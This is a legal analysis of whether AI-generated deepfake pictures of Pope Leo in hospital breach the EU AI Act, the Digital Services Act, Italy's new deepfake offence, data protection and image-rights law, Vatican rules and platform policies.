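A picture can meet the definition of a deepfake whatever the user's motives, even if they didn't mean to deceive anyone. The test also takes account of the likely audience, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI. A picture may qualify if a foreseeable part of that audience would take it for a photograph.

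But Article 50 probably imposes no duty on this user, because the AI Act exempts individuals who use AI "in the course of a purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission's examples of exempt use include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media, as this user did.

The Commission seems to have changed its mind on this. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 took the opposite view of a similar case, in which someone made a deepfake of a mayor and posted it publicly. The final version is easier on ordinary users, but it leaves a large gap in a law meant to reduce deception, because a private individual's post can reach as many people as a company's.

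The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that a public post isn't "purely personal". It interpreted very similar words in data protection law that way in the *Lindqvist* case of 2003. A volunteer in a Swedish parish had put information about her colleagues on a web page, and the court held that publishing it to an unlimited number of people on the internet was not a purely personal or household activity. A judge might not read the AI Act the same way, since it has a different purpose, but the user would be unwise to rely entirely on the Commission's example.

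The rules differ for anyone who regularly earns money from such posts, because the European Commission treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings a person an economic benefit. The TikTok account that posted the video of nuns and Jesus at Pope Francis's bedside offered lessons in making AI videos, so its owner would probably have to label a similar video of Leo today if the lessons brought in regular income. The same goes for a Facebook page run for advertising revenue. Running the page from outside the EU wouldn't exempt an operator who expected people in the EU to see its pictures. The Commission gives posting deepfakes on the open internet as an example of such a case.

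### Art, satire and angels

When a deepfake is evidently part of an artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, professional users still have to disclose the use of AI, but they can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film-maker, for instance, could put the notice in the opening titles instead of over the image.

The word "evidently" makes this exception hard to use for a hospital picture. The European Commission excludes anything whose nature might be unclear to the people who see it, and the full labelling duty applies to a deepfake that both informs and entertains. The Commission's examples of pictures that don't qualify include an AI image of celebrities doing things that never happened, with no fictional or satirical purpose. A realistic picture of Leo asleep in bed would not qualify either.

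Some pictures are too fanciful to count as deepfakes, such as the Commission's example of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The angel that sprouted wings and hugged Francis might also be too fanciful, although the bed, the nuns and the man in the bed looked ordinary, and some believers might think an angel possible. The picture of Francis in a respirator mask, which was used as satire, is a harder case. The person who posted it was mocking faith healers, but the joke was in the text, so someone who saw only the picture would have had no reason to think it was satire.

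### People who repost it, and the platforms

People who only repost the picture, and the social network that carries it, are not deployers because they have no control over the AI system that made it. The Commission encourages both to keep any marks and labels in place, but Article 50 doesn't require them to. A broadcaster that showed a fake of Leo made by a private person would not be a deployer either, though media law or professional codes might require it to tell viewers the image was fake.

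Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create for society and take reasonable steps to reduce them. One possible step listed in the act is to label realistic fakes prominently and give users a simple tool to report or mark them. The act covers fakes made with any technology, including ordinary photo editing.

This is a duty to manage risk across a whole service, so a platform doesn't automatically break the law by leaving one picture of a pope unlabelled. It would find it harder to show that it had complied if it ignored realistic fakes altogether. The act also gives anyone a way to report illegal content, and a platform that knows about such content and does nothing can become liable for it. To use that rule, Leo's representatives would first need to identify a law that the picture breaks.

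### The Italian offence

Harmful deepfakes have been a criminal offence in Italy since October 2025. Law 132 of 2025 added the offence to the penal code as Article 612-quater, immediately after the articles on stalking and on sharing sexual images without consent. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, sets out what a prosecutor has to prove, some of which would be easy to prove in the example.

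| Element | Applied to the picture of Leo |
| --- | --- |
| The accused handed over, published or otherwise spread it | Easy to prove for a public post, and sharing it with one other person can be enough |
| The person concerned did not consent | Easy, if Leo says so |
| Someone used AI to falsify or alter the picture | Fairly easy if it carries a watermark |
| It could deceive people into thinking it was genuine | Likely for a realistic picture with no label |
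| It caused unjust harm to the person concerned | Difficult |
| The accused acted intentionally | Difficult, especially for people who reposted it |

The penalty is one to five years in prison. The crime is spreading the picture, so making it and keeping it on a phone would not be an offence under this article.

The main obstacle to a prosecution is proving unjust harm. Rinaldini explains that lawmakers required actual harm, not just a risk of it. Leo really was in hospital and recovering, and there is no report that the October pictures caused him any loss or damaged his reputation. He could argue that a picture of him lying helpless injured his dignity or his privacy. A court might accept that, but it would have to treat the insult itself as the harm. Harm would be easier to prove if a fake had shown him being carried out dead and his family had believed it.

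The harm must also come from the accused person's own post. When hundreds of people share the same picture, it is hard to say how much harm any one of them added. The person harmed must be the person in the picture. If somebody used a fake image of Leo to collect donations, the donors would be victims of fraud, which is a separate crime.

Intent is also hard to prove. The user who made the picture knew it was fake, but may have wanted only to get people praying for the pope. Someone who reposted it may have thought it was a real photograph, and so had no intent to spread a fake. It is easier to show that a convincing picture could deceive people, but harder to convict those who reposted it, because they are more likely to have believed it.

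Prosecutors also normally need a formal complaint from the injured person, in this case Leo himself, who has three months from learning of the offence to file it. They can act without a complaint when the case is connected to another crime that they can pursue on their own initiative, when the victim is incapable because of age or illness, or when the target is a public authority attacked because of its functions.

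Leo was back at work within two days of surgery, so he could hardly be called incapable. It is less clear whether a pope counts as a "public authority" for this purpose, because he heads a foreign state and a Church, and lawmakers probably had Italian officials in mind. Even if he does count, the prosecutor would have to show that the user targeted him because of his functions, and a picture inviting prayers for him would be a poor example of that.

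Companies may also become liable for the offence. Rinaldini wrote in September that only the individual who committed it could yet be held liable, but that the Italian cabinet had approved a decree in August to make companies liable too. The planned fine was 200 to 700 units. Under the existing rules on company liability, a unit is worth €258 to €1,549, so the total could range from about €52,000 to almost €1.1 million. The fine would affect a firm that produced papal fakes as a business, but not the person in the example.

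Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, is the national authority for most AI Act cases. Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* (2026) reports that the decree setting out ACN's role, along with the Italian rules on inspections and penalties, took effect on 23 October, six days after Leo left hospital. While he was there, anyone making deepfakes professionally in Italy already had to label a fake picture of him, but the national enforcement rules were not yet in force.

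### Personal data and image rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, and the European Commission confirms that this includes deepfakes. The *Lindqvist* decision makes it hard for the user in the example to claim that a public post was a private matter, so the user may be free of the AI Act's labelling duty but still have to follow data protection law for the same picture.

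The user would then need a lawful reason to use Leo's face, and it is hard to think of a good one. The regulation also requires personal data to be accurate, which a fake hospital scene is not. The rules are stricter for health data. In *Lindqvist*, the court counted a mention of an injured foot as health data, so even an invented picture of a man in a hospital bed may well qualify. Leo had announced his operation himself, which the user could raise in defence, but he had not released a picture of himself in bed.

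Leo could ask the user to delete the picture, complain to Italy's data protection authority or go to court. Member states have to balance these rights against freedom of expression, which gives journalists, artists and satirists more freedom to use such pictures. A newspaper that printed the fake with the word "false" across it, to warn its readers, would have a strong defence.

Italy's 1941 copyright law prohibits publishing a person's portrait without consent, with exceptions for famous people, holders of public office and events of public interest. These exceptions do not apply if publication would harm the person's honour, reputation or dignity. Article 10 of the Italian civil code lets a court order the publisher to stop and to pay damages.

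A photographer who photographed Leo leaving the Gemelli could rely on the exceptions, which exist largely to keep the public informed. The user in the example would find it harder to use them, because the picture shows something that never happened. Judges developed these rules for photographs, films and lookalikes, and it is partly a guess how they would apply them to a generated picture of a pope. Still, Leo would not have to prove a crime, and a takedown order would probably help him more than a prosecution.

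### Vatican rules

A decree by Vatican City's legislative commission set guidelines for the use of AI there from January 2025. The guidelines don't bind private users outside Vatican City, even in Rome. The Church's ban on photographing a sick pope doesn't cover AI-generated pictures.

In December 2009, after a rise in unauthorised uses, the Holy See issued a declaration on the pope's name, image and coat of arms. It asserted a right to protect the figure of the pope and asked people to get permission before using anything that refers directly to him or his office. An Italian court wouldn't enforce the declaration as law, but the declaration would make it hard for anyone who used the pope's image without permission to claim that the Vatican had tacitly agreed.

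The most unusual protection is in the Lateran Treaty of 1929, which created Vatican City. In Article 8, Italy agreed to punish public insults to the pope on its territory in the same way as insults to the king. This would cover the picture in the example only if it were an insult. A cruel picture of a humiliated pope might come close, but a quiet scene of a patient in bed would not.

### What the platforms and image generators allow

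Platforms can remove a legal picture because users agree to the company's rules when they open an account. These are the main rules on realistic AI content that four companies had published by late 2025. The companies revise their rules often, so some details may have changed by October 2026.

| Company | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Users had to label realistic AI video and audio, but not still images. Meta added an "AI info" label to images when it detected signals from AI tools |
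| TikTok | Users had to label realistic AI images, video and audio. TikTok banned some misleading content about public figures and important events even with a label |
| YouTube | Creators had to disclose realistic AI content. People could ask YouTube to remove material that imitated their face or voice |
| X | Users could not post fabricated media likely to deceive people and cause harm. X could label or remove it |

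The user in the example would have broken TikTok's rule by leaving out the label. Facebook would have allowed the same post unless it broke another rule, and Meta would have labelled it only if its software found a mark. On X, whether the post broke the rules would again depend on the question of harm.

The companies that make image generators had become more permissive about pictures of famous people. In March 2025 OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures in ChatGPT by default and let those who objected opt out. Nobody has reported whether Leo or the Vatican did so. Grok evidently generated images of Pope Francis in hospital in February 2025, since its logo was on several of the fakes. Google announced in August 2024 that Gemini would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. But the fake of Friedrich Merz with Jeffrey Epstein that Lead Stories examined in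 September 2026 carried a Google watermark, so either Google had relaxed the rule by then or somebody had bypassed it.

Platforms labelled AI-generated content poorly in tests journalists ran in 2025. The media site Indicator posted about 500 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where they could easily miss it.

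Both tests came before Article 50 applied, and platforms may have improved since. If they hadn't, an AI-generated picture of the pope posted without a label in October 2026 would have had a good chance of staying unlabelled, even with a machine-readable watermark.

### Complaints and removals

There is no known complaint, removal or investigation over the October pictures. Famiglia Cristiana mentions none in its headline or summary, and neither does Crónica Central in its summary of Newtral's findings. But both published within days of the pictures' appearance, when a complaint would hardly have had time to become news.

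A platform could also have removed copies without the public noticing. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals to the affected users and to send their reasons to a public EU database. But the entries don't identify the people involved, so a deleted picture of Leo would be very hard to find there.

The deadline for a criminal complaint in Italy had not passed by early December. If Leo first learned of the pictures on 16 October, the day of Newtral's fact-check, he would have until about mid-January 2027 to file one.
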